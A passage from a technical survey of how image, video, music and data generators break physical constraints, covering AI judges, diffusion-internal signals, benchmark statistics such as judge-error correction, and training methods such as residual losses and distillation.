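| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4 | 93.3 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6 | 100.0 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 100.0 | 1.9 |
| People | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

Sixteen of the 20 models flagged fewer than half of the faulty images. The most sensitive one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reported faults in half of the real photographs.

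The chance that a flag is correct depends on how common faults are. Suppose one generated image in ten has a fault, and a model flags faultless generated images as often as it flags real photographs. Out of 1,000 images, Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag about 99 of the 100 faulty ones and 447 of the 900 faultless ones, so 18 percent of its flags would be correct. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the share would be 58 percent.

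A model can also correctly flag an output for the wrong reason. In one picture of a man holding a banana, several models reported a fault, but most pointed to the wrong place and none described it correctly. An editing tool that relied on the wrong location would alter a part of the picture that had no fault.

The researchers made the fault in 119 of the images by repainting part of a body, so they could also show the models the originals. They asked where the fault was and what was wrong, with "none of these" as an option. The three models that did best on the faulty images never answered all three questions correctly for an original. When given no image, Claude Opus 4.6 chose a description of a fault or "none of these" in 68 percent of cases, although it could have answered that no image was provided. GPT-5.4 always answered that no image was provided.

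People scored almost perfectly partly because the researchers kept only faults that were easy to see and describe. Subtler faults would probably be harder for both people and models. The models date from 2025 and the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Breaking the task into smaller questions helps. *TerraVis* first asks a model whether the image shows a real-world object or scene, then checks for 18 kinds of fault one at a time, and then asks whether each fault affects something central to the picture. With $N_{\text{maj}}$ major and $N_{\text{min}}$ minor faults, the score is

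$$S = \exp[-\lambda(N_{\text{maj}} + \alpha N_{\text{min}})],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, the weight of a minor fault. On images from five generators, this score agreed with human ratings better than any existing measure in the comparison. It also did better than giving a model all the instructions at once and asking for an overall judgment.

Agreement with ratings across many images doesn't guarantee a correct decision about one. An image scores exactly 1 only if the model finds no fault, and each of the 18 questions could raise a false alarm. If each question had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and the errors were independent, 17 percent of faultless images would score below 1. At a rate of 3 percent, 42 percent would. The 18 kinds of fault also include garbled text and objects that don't suit the scene, which may not break any physical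 limit.

### Signals from inside the generator

The generator itself can provide evidence about its output. Aithal and colleagues, who found that a diffusion model's predicted clean sample fluctuates more when the final result is faulty, measure this fluctuation as a variance:

$$V = \frac{1}{|T_2 - T_1|}\sum_{t=T_1}^{T_2}\left(\hat{x}_0^{(t)} - \bar{x}_0\right)^2.$$

Here $\hat{x}_0^{(t)}$ is the predicted clean sample at step $t$, and $\bar{x}_0$ is its average between steps $T_1$ and $T_2$. For an image, the method averages the variance over all pixels. A pixel with predictions of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 at three consecutive steps has a variance of 0.13, while one with a prediction of 0.9 at all three has a variance of zero. The program can record the predictions during sampling, or it can add noise to a finished sample several times and predict the clean sample from each noisy version.

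The best steps to measure depend on the data. For numbers drawn from three clusters, Aithal and colleagues used the last 15 steps. For the pictures of shapes, they used a much earlier stretch, from step 850 down to 700 of 1,000, because the number of shapes was usually settled by then.

The threshold that caught 80 percent of the faulty hands and kept 81 percent of the correct ones left about 8 faulty hands among the 79 that passed. The filter lowered the share of faulty hands from 31 to 10 percent, but it discarded nearly two fifths of the images. The catch rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 40 faulty hands, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 65 to 90 percent.

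Sobieski and colleagues instead use an output's *local intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which it can vary. To estimate it, they add a little noise to the finished image, have the network predict that noise, and measure the squared error of the prediction.

This error measures a dimension because of how noise relates to the set of plausible images. Suppose that near the image, this set is a flat surface with $d$ dimensions in the much larger space of all pixel values. Noise that pushes the image off the surface produces something implausible, so the network can recognise it and predict it correctly. Noise along the surface produces another plausible image, such as a hand with slightly more spread fingers, so the network can't detect it. If $P\epsilon$ is the part of the noise $\epsilon$ that lies along the surface, the average error is

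$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta \rVert^2 \approx \mathbb{E}\,\lVert P\epsilon \rVert^2 = d,$$

since each direction contributes 1 on average. For points on a line in a plane, for example, the network can remove the noise across the line but not the noise along it, so the average error is 1.

In the comparison on hands, Sobieski and colleagues also tested a third signal, which is how much the finished images differ when the starting noise is changed slightly 32 times. This signal did slightly better than the variance but worse than the intrinsic dimension, which also takes far fewer runs of the network. With their 40-step sampler, generating 32 new images takes 1,280 runs, while estimating the dimension from 32 noise samples takes 32. However, the dimension works well only at a suitable noise level, which they chose by comparing its performance at different levels.

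Changing the dimension provides further evidence that it matters. When Sobieski and colleagues adjusted the sampling process to lower the dimension whenever it was unusually high, the share of hands that people judged faulty fell from 29.3 to 9.0 percent. Some of the improvement may come from the adjustment also pushing samples towards outputs to which the model assigns higher probability.

The method worked less well on Stable Diffusion XL, a large text-to-image model. In a test on 64 pictures of hands, the share with faults fell only from 77.1 to 53.1 percent, and no single setting corrected every kind of fault. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that a high dimension may indicate an extra finger in one picture and an elaborate background in another.

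Neither signal directly measures whether an output breaks a physical limit. A generator that has learned to draw six-fingered hands confidently could produce one with a low variance and a normal dimension. Both methods also require access to the network, so they are of little use to someone who has only a picture.

### Unplayable notes in finished recordings

For MUSEBENCH, Liu and colleagues gathered 361,166 tracks (about 5,300 hours), including music by people and by ten generators. They report the same out-of-range guitar notes and wind melodies with no pauses for breath, as well as AI-generated piano passages with more than ten notes at once. They show examples but don't count how often each fault occurs in either the generated or the human music.

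All ten generators produce audio, so identifying these notes depends on transcription, and Liu and colleagues give no error rate for it. In a full band, a low note that a transcription program assigns to the guitar may belong to the bass.

A correctly transcribed recording can seem to break a physical limit and still be possible to perform or produce. The sustain pedal lets one pianist keep far more than ten notes sounding, and a recording may contain two pianists. Many guitarists tune below E2 or play seven-string guitars, whose lowest string is usually B1. A guitarist can also go above E6 by lightly touching the highest string near the fourth fret, which produces a clear overtone at about note 92. A wind melody with no pause for breath may come from circular breathing or from several takes that a producer joined.

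Producers also program parts for sampled pianos and guitars, so a generator trained on finished recordings may have learned from parts that no person could play. A chord with too many notes for one pianist is proof of a fault only if the track is supposed to be a performance by one pianist and the pianist would have to strike or hold all the notes at once.

### What music detectors respond to

Liu and colleagues also tested 11 detectors of AI-generated music, some of which scored 100 percent on the collection's own test tracks. These scores are not evidence that the detectors recognise unplayable music. To find out what the detectors respond to, the team removed one band of frequencies at a time and measured how many more AI tracks each detector missed.

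For singing, several detectors relied on bands between about 5.6 and 12 kHz, and for instrumental music, two of the best relied on 12 to 18 kHz. The highest piano key sounds at about 4.2 kHz and E6 on a guitar at 1.3 kHz, so these bands contain overtones, breath noise and cymbals but not the basic pitch of any note on either instrument. Some other detectors relied on low frequencies, where those pitches lie, but the analysis doesn't link this to playability.

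The detectors also did much worse on unfamiliar human music. Liu and colleagues ran them on 8,672 tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010. The table compares the results with each detector's balanced accuracy on the original test tracks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of human and AI tracks that a detector labels correctly.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on test tracks (%) | Older human tracks labelled human (%) |
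|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+Spec | 100.0 | 28.4 |
| AST | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 99.8 | 43.5 |
| ViT | 99.7 | 40.7 |
| SpecTTTra | 99.5 | 39.7 |
| Deezer | 97.6 | 94.4 |

ResNet18+Spec made no errors on the human test tracks but labelled more than 70 percent of the older human tracks as AI. It probably learned features of the particular human recordings in its training set.

Deezer's detector did best on the older tracks. It detects regularly spaced peaks in the spectrum, which many generators leave behind when they expand a compressed representation into sound. But it missed 93.6 percent of AI tracks after Liu and colleagues shifted their pitch by one or two semitones and changed their speed by 10 percent. These small changes move the peaks but would rarely make an unplayable part playable.

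Even a perfect detector of AI music would not test whether a person could play the music, because it should flag a generated solo that any guitarist could play and pass a part that a producer programmed and nobody could play. Liu and colleagues suggest that future detectors could also use playability violations as evidence. This would require a reliable way to transcribe the music and a count of how often the same violations appear in recordings by people.

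## Measuring how often a model breaks a constraint

One impossible chord shows that a model can break a limit, but someone choosing between two models needs to know how often each one does, which is its violation rate. The measured rate depends on the prompts, what counts as one output, the sample size and the accuracy of the judge.

### Prompts, units and samples

The prompts have to ask for outputs that could break the constraint. Pictures of landscapes, for example, can't be used to measure errors in hands. HAF-Bench, which Li and colleagues used to measure errors in pictures of people, has 100 prompts in each of five categories: single body parts, hand gestures with a set meaning, contact between parts of one body, contact with objects, and full-body poses. A language model wrote the prompts, and the team removed the ambiguous ones.

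The measured rate also depends on the unit counted. If one generated hand in ten is faulty and the faults are independent, 19 percent of pictures with two hands contain a fault. Likewise, if 1 percent of bars in generated music are faulty, again independently, 28 percent of 32-bar pieces contain at least one fault. HAF-Bench reports an *anatomical error rate*, the share of images with any anatomical fault, so a picture with one bad finger counts the same as a picture with three badly deformed bodies.

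For a true rate $p$ and $n$ independent outputs, the 95 percent margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a rate of 41.7 percent, 500 images give a margin of 4.3 points. Li and colleagues averaged over five images per prompt, which would cut the margin to 1.9 points if all 2,500 images were independent. Images from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the real margin is between the two. Rare faults need larger samples. Measuring a rate of 1 percent to within half a point takes about 1,500 outputs.

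### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge catches a share $s$ of the real faults and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the good outputs. If the true violation rate is $v$, the share of outputs it flags is

$$f = s\,v + a\,(1-v), \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

The formula epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test also corrects a judge's flag rate for the judge's errors. If a judge flags 12 percent of outputs, catches 80 percent of real faults and wrongly flags 5 percent of good outputs, the true fault rate is $(0.12-0.05)/(0.80-0.05)$, or about 9.3 percent. In 1,000 outputs, about 93 would be faulty, and the judge would flag about 75 of those and about 45 good ones, for a total of 120 flags.

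When faults are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. A false-alarm estimate of 5 percent from 200 good images has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the true false-alarm rate were 2 percent, the corrected rate would rise to 12.8 percent, and if it were 8 percent, the corrected rate would fall to 5.6 percent.

Dividing by $s-a$ also magnifies every other error, so a weak judge is nearly useless for measuring rates. *MagicMirror* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several judges against human labels of generated images. It reports the share of faulty images each judge caught and the share of its flags that were right. We can calculate the false-alarm rate from those two figures if we assume that half of the test images were faulty, which is roughly the share in the paper's full collection.

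| Judge | Faulty images caught (%) | Flags that were right (%) | Good images flagged (%), calculated | $s-a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.9 | 62.2 | 19 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.6 | 55.8 | 63 | 0.16 |
| MagicAssessor-7B, trained for this task | 63.8 | 77.6 | 18 | 0.45 |

An error of one percentage point in the share of flagged images becomes an error of about six points in the corrected rate when Gemini 2.5 Pro is the judge, and about two points with the specially trained judge.

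HAF-Bench uses a newer judge, Gemini 3 Pro, which agreed with people in 82 percent of cases. That figure isn't enough for the correction, because it doesn't separate false alarms from missed faults, but it does limit what the true rate can be. If it applies to FLUX.1-dev's images and people are always right, the true rate lies between 23.7 percent, if every disagreement is a false alarm, and 59.7 percent, if every one is a missed fault. It equals the reported 41.7 percent only if the two kinds of error are equally common.

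Comparing two models is safer than estimating one model's rate, provided the judge has the same error rates on both. The false alarms then cancel, and the true difference is the measured difference divided by $s-a$, where $s$ is the share of real violations the judge catches and $a$ is the share of valid images it wrongly flags. The true difference is therefore at least as large as the measured one. Extra training on anatomy lowered FLUX.1-dev's measured rate to 28.9 percent and SDXL's from 87.3 to 76.4 percent, and people who rated images from the whole benchmark also found fewer errors after training.

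A judge's error rates can change from one set of images to another, so the labelled sample should come from the outputs under study. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026), which studies image models that draw things a prompt mentions but doesn't call for, had checked its automatic labels only on a curated set. For ordinary prompts, it therefore used a new sample labelled by people and replaced each automatic label with the proportions of human labels observed for it. In the worked example, 62 percent of flagged outputs and 2.1 percent of unflagged ones are faulty, so the rate is $0.12 \times 0.62 + 0.88 \times 0.021$, again about 9.3 percent.

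Human raters also make mistakes, so a corrected rate is only as accurate as the labels used to correct it. In one *TerraVis* example, all three human raters missed real faults that the automatic judge found. In another, the judge gave a perfect score to an image that all three raters gave the lowest mark. The raters' marks for a third image ranged from 1 to 5, the entire scale.

Running the checker on real data gives a baseline. If it flags 3 percent of real guitar recordings and 3 percent of generated ones, the test gives no evidence that the generated recordings break the constraint more often than the real ones.

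### Why average similarity misses violations

Developers have usually compared image generators by the *Fréchet inception distance*, or FID. A network trained to recognise objects turns each real and each generated image into a list of numbers, called features. FID then compares the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the real features with those of the generated ones:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

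A lower value means that the two collections are more alike. No step asks whether any single image is possible.

The distance can be exactly zero while half of the outputs break a rule. In the earlier example, three symbols, each +1 or −1, must have a product of +1. If the features are the symbols themselves, then across the valid sequences each symbol averages zero and no two symbols are correlated. The same is true of sequences chosen at random, half of which break the rule, so the means and covariances match and the distance is zero.

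Rare faults also barely change the distance. Suppose a fault shifts one feature by one standard deviation. The distance would be 1 if every image had the fault but about 0.003 if 5 percent did, because the shift in the mean would be one twentieth as large and the formula squares it.

The video counterpart is the Fréchet video distance. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* that it captures the overall distribution of features but doesn't penalise physically implausible events. They measured realism separately by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asking which was generated. Sora's videos were the hardest to identify. Gemini was right 55.6 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. Yet Sora had the lowest physics score of the eight models, partly because it often cut to another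 shot, which lowers the score. The correlation between realism and physics across the models was not statistically significant, but with so few models only a very strong correlation would have been.

### Low rates from easy outputs

A generator can lower its violation rate by avoiding the situations in which it fails. Suppose two models each draw 1,000 pictures of people. Model A shows hands in 900 of them, and 180 of those have faulty hands. Model B often puts hands in pockets or outside the frame, so it shows them in only 300 pictures, and 90 of those have faulty hands. B's violation rate is half of A's over all images (9 percent against 18) but higher than A's over images with visible hands (30 percent against 20).

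The remedy is to report how many outputs the constraint applied to and how many of those broke it. Evaluators can also prompt for hard cases, such as a hand with all its fingers spread towards the camera, and count a missing hand as a failure to follow the prompt. Even among images that show hands, the violation rate can be misleadingly low if the model draws only relaxed, open hands, so the poses need to be compared with those in real photographs of the same subjects. In music, the equivalent is to compare the number of chords, the speed and the range with those of real pieces, because a generator that writes only slow single-note melodies will break few limits on the player's hands.

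HAF-Bench's gesture and object prompts make hands hard to avoid, but a model can still score better by hiding fingers because the benchmark's judge ignores hidden ones.

Judges can reward avoidance in another way. Wang and colleagues found few correct hands among their generated images, and warned that a judge trained on those images could learn to label any picture with hands as faulty. A generator tuned to score well with such a judge would do best by leaving hands out. To prevent this, the team added more correct hands to the training data.

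### Anatomy in 2026

The largest set of human judgements is Wang and colleagues' collection of 343,269 labelled images. Of their 50,000 prompts, 23,000 came from real users, 23,000 combine objects with artistic styles, and 4,000 are about people. About half of the images had at least one fault. Among the models they list, the share of images with a fault ranged from 37.0 percent for FLUX.1-dev to 60.4 percent for Stable Diffusion 3, with Midjourney at 42.1 percent and Stable Diffusion 3.5 at 58.5 percent.

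These rates include misshapen objects and things that merge where they overlap, as well as faults of human anatomy, which appear in 61.5 percent of the labels. FLUX.1-dev's 37.0 percent on mixed prompts is therefore not directly comparable with its 41.7 percent on HAF-Bench, which counts only anatomical faults and uses only prompts that involve a person.

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. For the leading commercial models, the best recent evidence comes from *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), in which professional annotators rated 18 models from 1 to 10 using 1,000 prompts for each of five qualities. On real-world fidelity, OpenAI's successive models scored 4.98 (GPT Image 1), 7.29 (GPT Image 1.5) and 8.80 (GPT Image 2). Google's Nano Banana 2.0 scored 8.64 and FLUX 2 Pro scored 3.41.

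That is a large improvement, but an average rating isn't enough to calculate a violation rate. A mean of 8.8 could come from a model whose images nearly all score close to 9, or from one that scores 9.7 on nine images in ten and 1 on the tenth. None of these studies gives an anatomical error rate for GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana 2.0, so they don't show whether one hand in 20 is still wrong or one in 2,000.

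### Motion in generated video

Video benchmarks mostly report scores between 0 and 1, or 0 and 100, that measure how closely a video matches what physics predicts, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40 percent of the videos obey the physical law being tested.

Motamed and colleagues published Physics-IQ, the early baseline, in January 2025. They filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each from three angles, for a total of 396 eight-second videos. A model receives either the first three seconds or only the last frame of those seconds, and generates the next five seconds. The score compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos, as well as the pixels themselves. A score of 100 corresponds to the match between two real takes of the same experiment, since even those differ slightly. The best model, VideoPoet, scored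 29.5 when given three seconds of video. The best score from a single frame was 22.8.

Since the benchmark compares each video with one recording, a model also loses points for an outcome that is possible but didn't happen. The recordings and prompts had faults of their own. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear prompts in 34.8 percent of the 198 test videos. In 29.8 percent, the recording contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment, which the score treated as part of the physics. They rewrote the prompts, removed the stray movement and scored each video separately:

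$$S = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\!\left(1, \frac{r_E}{v_E}\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\min\!\left(1, \frac{v_k}{r_k}\right)\right].$$

$v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ measure how well the moving regions of the generated and real videos overlap, and $v_E$ is the squared pixel error. The $r$ values are the same quantities computed for the second real take.

The repairs changed the order of four of the 15 pairs among the six models they tested. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, partly because the stray movement had raised its score. They also found that Sora 2, which users can only access through OpenAI's service, did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so a rate for a hosted model should include the test date.

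The newest scores use the repaired benchmark. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports a score of 45.5 from a single frame, the highest of 17 models in a comparison based on results from 16 September 2026. In November, *Get the Next Moment Right* (2026) reported that the model MiniMax H3 scored 36.4 from a single frame and 42.9 from three seconds of video. Adding a planning program that generates the video in short clips and checks each one raised the second score to 47.4.

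The new formula alone raised the score of every model that Rädsch and colleagues tested, so the scores of 29.5 and 47.4 are not directly comparable. Scores within the new version are comparable, and they show uneven progress. CogVideoX-5B, an open model from 2024, gets 29.3 from a single frame. The newer LTX-2.5 gets 25.4, slightly less than an earlier version of LTX, although it beats that version by 44.7 to 39.9 from three seconds of video. Even the best models score less than half of what a second real take would.

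Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid comparing with a recording. A generated video has no known scale or frame rate, so nobody can measure whether a ball in it falls at the right speed. But two objects in the same scene must keep a fixed relation. Two blocks of different mass that slide down identical ramps arrive together, for instance, because the acceleration doesn't depend on mass. For quantities $F_1$ and $F_2$ that should be equal, the score is

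$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}.$$

If one block arrives after 1 second and the other after 1.5, the score is $1 - 0.5/2.5 = 0.8$.

They built 529 scenes from filmed experiments, covering eight kinds of motion, and gave six generators the first frame of each scene and a text prompt. The table shows four of the nine columns they report.

| Generator | Falling balls | Blocks on ramps | Momentum | Average over all eight |
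|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-14B | 0.540 | 0.709 | 0.017 | 0.419 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.295 | 0.852 | 0.054 | 0.409 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.524 | 0.387 | 0.000 | 0.379 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 0.220 | 0.307 | 0.067 | 0.205 |
| Cosmos-2.5-14B | 0.365 | 0.319 | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Cosmos-2.5-2B | 0.378 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 0.148 |

All six scored about 0.8 on VBench, a common test of visual quality. Larger versions did better on average, but not on every kind of motion.

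Some of the low scores probably have causes other than a broken law. For momentum, the score is the share of scenes in which the right block travels farther. Guessing would score about half, so scores near zero suggest that many videos had no usable collision. Thozhiyoor and colleagues acknowledge that missing or deformed objects can count against a model. Before scoring, they also removed videos without the basic motion, such as those in which a dropped object doesn't fall. This can favour a generator that often fails completely, so a reader needs to know how many of each model's videos were removed.

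They also tested whether four vision-language models could spot violations in real videos and in simulated ones, some of which were made to break the physical law. The best model was right 66 percent of the time, and the other three between 50 and 55 percent. If half of the videos contained violations, $s-a$ would be 0.32 for the best model and 0.09 or less for the others, so none of them could replace measuring the motion.

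*Apple-π* (July 2026) removed the uncertainty about the right outcome in another way, by writing the masses, speeds and angles onto the first frame. It has 400 cases from mechanics: 243 simulated, 121 filmed for the purpose and 36 from the internet. Eleven models attempted five tasks per case, three times each. The tasks include copying the numbers, choosing the right formula and generating the motion that follows, which is the hardest.

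The best video model, Seedance 2.0, averaged 0.473 over the five tasks and 0.315 on generating the motion. Veo 3.1 scored 0.313 overall and 0.160 on the motion. The image models GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 averaged about 0.70 overall and 0.41 on the motion, but they drew a few still frames, while the video models had to produce a whole sequence.

The overall averages are a poor measure of feasibility because most of the tasks test reading and drawing. In the formula task, the model picks one of four options and has to write the answer legibly in the last frame. Wan2.2 scored 0.009, far below the 0.25 that a model able to write would get by guessing. The motion score is the relevant measure, and every model scored below half the maximum on it.

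### Measurements that agree too well

Generated readings can satisfy a law of physics too exactly to be real measurements. A voltmeter and a current sensor each add their own noise, so measured voltage divided by measured current varies slightly between readings even when the resistance is constant. If both instruments have independent errors of 1 percent, the ratio varies by about 1.4 percent.

In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (November 2026), Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua compared real readings from a short circuit protected by diodes with data from GPT-5.2, a language model. The model either wrote a program that produced the readings or wrote out the numbers directly. They tried each method with two prompts, one giving only the basic voltages and currents and the other giving the full laboratory procedure.

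In one test, Kimuya and colleagues subtracted voltage divided by current from the resistance listed in the same row. The typical difference was 0.0058 ohms in the real data and $5.3 \times 10^{-17}$ ohms in the generated data, about the size of a computer's rounding error. They conclude that the model treated Ohm's law as an algebraic identity and left out the independent noise of real instruments.

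The test is weaker evidence than that gap suggests. The program written from the basic prompt calculated resistance as voltage divided by current, so the difference would be almost zero however noisy those two readings were. A real experiment that calculated its resistance column the same way would also fail the test.

Other results are harder to dismiss. With a 2.5-volt supply, the real circuit settled at 0.91 volts and 8.5 amperes, while the data from the basic prompt showed 2.5 volts and 50 amperes. With the full procedure, the program's voltages all stayed below 0.3 volts, where the diodes barely conduct. Kurtosis, a measure of extreme values, is near zero for ordinary instrument noise but was 65.4 in the program's data.

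Kimuya and colleagues tested one circuit and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced. That can't establish their claim that the result reflects a general limit on what language models can do. They also compared only a handful of data sets, so their study doesn't measure how often generated measurements fail.

### Playability has no rate yet

Nobody seems to have published the share of generated performances that are impossible to play. MUSEBENCH gives no counts, and the note-by-note scores in *Text2Score* can't be converted into a share of pieces because that share depends on how the errors are distributed. If one note in 44 is out of range and the errors are independent, about 99 percent of 200-note parts contain at least one. If the errors all fall in a few parts that are entirely out of range, only about 2 percent of parts are affected.

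The same procedure would work for a model that produces recordings. A researcher could ask it for solo guitar pieces in standard tuning, transcribe them and count the bars that break a rule. Running the checker on real solo recordings would give the false-alarm rate, and running it on deliberately unplayable bars, rendered with a sampled guitar, would give the catch rate. Suppose the checker flags 6 percent of the generated bars, 4 percent of the real ones and 90 percent of the unplayable ones. The corrected rate is then $(0.06-0.04)/(0.90-0.04)$, or 2.3 percent, so most of the flags on generated bars would be errors in transcription or in the rule.

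## Making a model respect a constraint that has been written down

Once a limit is written as a test that a program can run, developers can apply it while they train a model, while the model generates, or after it has finished. The table lists the methods in that order. Several need more than a yes-or-no test and use a *constraint residual*, a number that is zero when the limit holds and grows as the output violates the limit more. They also use the residual's gradient, which shows how to change the output to shrink the residual fastest.

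| Method | When it acts | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual or playability loss | Training | A residual with a gradient | Nothing about any single output |
| Infeasible examples | Training | Outputs that break the limit | Nothing about any single output |
| Preference pairs | Extra training | Matching good and faulty outputs | Nothing about any single output |
| Masking | Generation | A rule that works on unfinished outputs | Every finished output obeys the rule |
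| Guidance | Generation | A residual with a gradient, at every step | Nothing about any single output |
| Projection | Generation | A way to find the nearest feasible output | Every output obeys, if projection comes last |
| Change of variables | Generation | A formula that yields only feasible outputs | Every output obeys |
| Rejection | After generation | A yes-or-no test | Every output that passes obeys, if the test is right |

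### A residual in the training loss

Bastek, Sun and Kochmann (2024), in *Physics-Informed Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model on a problem called Darcy flow, in which fluid seeps through a porous material. Each output contains two maps of the same square. One gives the permeability $K$, which is how easily the fluid passes, and the other gives the pressure $p$. Fluid moves at a rate of $-K\nabla p$, where $\nabla p$ is the slope of the pressure, and the net flow out of any point has to equal the amount $f$ that a source supplies there. The residual at each point is therefore

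$$r = \nabla\cdot(-K\nabla p) - f.$$

They add the squared residuals to the ordinary diffusion loss:

$$\lambda_t\,\lVert x_0 - \hat{x}_0\rVert^2 + \frac{c}{2\Sigma_t}\,\lVert r(\hat{x}_0)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat{x}_0$ is the predicted clean sample, $\lambda_t$ is the usual weight for the noise level, and $c$ sets the penalty's strength. $\Sigma_t$, the variance of the noise in one sampling step, shrinks towards the end of sampling, so the penalty is strongest when the sample is nearly clean.

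After training on 10,000 pairs of maps, the model's residual was about 100 times smaller than that of the same network trained without the penalty. Training took about 23 percent longer, and generation was no slower. The gain was much smaller on a harder task, designing stiff, load-bearing parts from a fixed amount of material. The residual fell by 33 percent for kinds of load and support seen in training and by 35 percent for new ones.

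Zhang, Wang and Zou (2025) found a smaller gain when they also tested the penalty on Darcy flow in *Physics-Informed Distillation of Diffusion Models for PDE-Constrained Generation*. The mean squared residual fell by only 22 percent, whereas a hundredfold drop in the residual would have cut its square about ten-thousandfold. They used a different kind of network, and they may have tuned the penalty less carefully because they were comparing it with their own method. Still, the benefit seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

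### The Jensen gap

The penalty measures the residual of the predicted clean sample. This prediction is an average of all the clean outputs that could have produced the noisy one, so it can violate the constraint even when each of those outputs satisfies it.

Suppose the clean value is +1 or −1, each equally often, and must satisfy $x^2 = 1$, so the residual is $x^2 - 1$. For a noisy value exactly midway, the best prediction is 0. Its residual is −1, so the loss penalises it, even though both possible answers obey the rule. In symbols,

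$$r(\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]) \neq \mathbb{E}[r(x_0) \mid x_t].$$

The difference between the two sides is the *Jensen gap*, after Johan Jensen's inequality about averages.

The gap gives the network two conflicting targets. If it predicts $g$ at the midpoint, its average squared error is $1 + g^2$, which is smallest at 0. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the total is

$$1 + g^2 + \lambda(g^2 - 1)^2.$$

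For any $\lambda$ above one half, the minimum moves to $g^2 = 1 - 1/(2\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1$ the best predictions are ±0.71, and at $\lambda = 50$ they are ±0.995. The network then predicts a value near one answer where it should predict the average. Each sampling step depends on that prediction, so the error can change how often the sampler ends at each answer. Bastek and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and weaken the penalty at high noise levels because the average is least like a real output there.

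Some constraints have no gap because the average of valid samples also satisfies them. If every electrocardiogram satisfies II = I + III, so does their average, and an average of pitches within a guitar's range is also within it. The gap appears when the constraint multiplies generated quantities or allows separate alternatives. In Darcy flow, for example, a permeability of 1 with a pressure slope of 2 gives the same flow as a permeability of 2 with a slope of 1. Averaging the two cases gives 1.5 for both quantities and a flow of 2.25 instead of 2.

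Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect in a test with two coordinates, one of which had to be exactly +1 or −1. They used the exact formula for the ideal noise estimate, so there was no training error, and steered the sampling with a loss computed on the predicted clean sample. The free coordinate was accurate, but the constrained one took values other than +1 and −1.

The evidence on how the penalty affects training is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that it considerably raised the ordinary diffusion loss on a viscous flow problem. On Darcy flow, Bastek and colleagues found that the penalty left the test loss about the same and reduced overfitting.

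### Scoring finished outputs

A developer can avoid the gap by measuring the residual only on finished outputs. Zhang and colleagues do this after the main training, in a stage called distillation:

1. Train a diffusion model in the ordinary way, without the constraint.
2. Draw random noise $\epsilon$ and run the model's deterministic sampler to get a finished output $x_0$. Repeat this many times.
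3. Train a second network $d$ to go from the noise to the output in one step, with the loss $\lVert d(\epsilon) - x_0\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert r(d(\epsilon))\rVert^2$.

In the example with +1 and −1, each draw of noise leads to one finished value, so the second network never has to predict an average of the two. A smooth network will still produce some values in between, near the point where the outcome switches from −1 to +1. Penalizing those values is correct, because they are actual outputs that break the rule.

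On Darcy flow, the mean squared residual was 86 percent lower than the original model's, and the outputs matched the real data about as well as the original's did. Generating one output took 4 milliseconds. An optional last step adjusts the starting noise 80 times to reduce the residual further. It brought the reduction to 91 percent but took more than a second per output. The second network learns from the first one's outputs, so it can inherit faults such as a lack of variety. Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods on two other equations. Three of the four quality figures they give for the residual loss are identical for both equations, probably because of a copying error, so those results are hard to use.

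Bastek and colleagues tried a version of the same idea that needs less compute, using the result of two quick sampling steps in place of the predicted clean sample. Training took 69 percent longer than usual. This version did slightly better than the ordinary one on load-bearing parts and worse on Darcy flow.

*Integration Matters* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026) identifies another fault in the residual loss, similar to the exposure bias of next-token models. At low noise, the noisy real data used in training already nearly satisfy the constraint, so the penalty is close to zero. The network therefore learns almost nothing about correcting the violations that arise when it works on its own output.

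One method runs the whole generation process during training, from pure noise through every sampling step, and a program measures how much the final output violates the constraint. The method then traces how each step affected the violation and adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce it. It also keeps the ordinary diffusion loss so that the outputs stay close to the data.

The test used simulated paths of ten balls bouncing in a box, which may not overlap or leave it. The table compares four models with the simulator. The last two columns give the largest jump a ball makes between frames and the largest change in total kinetic energy, which should stay constant.

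| Method | Overlap rate (%) | Outside the box (%) | Largest jump | Largest energy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 39.82 | 6.01 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Residual loss, as extra training | 29.15 | 6.40 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
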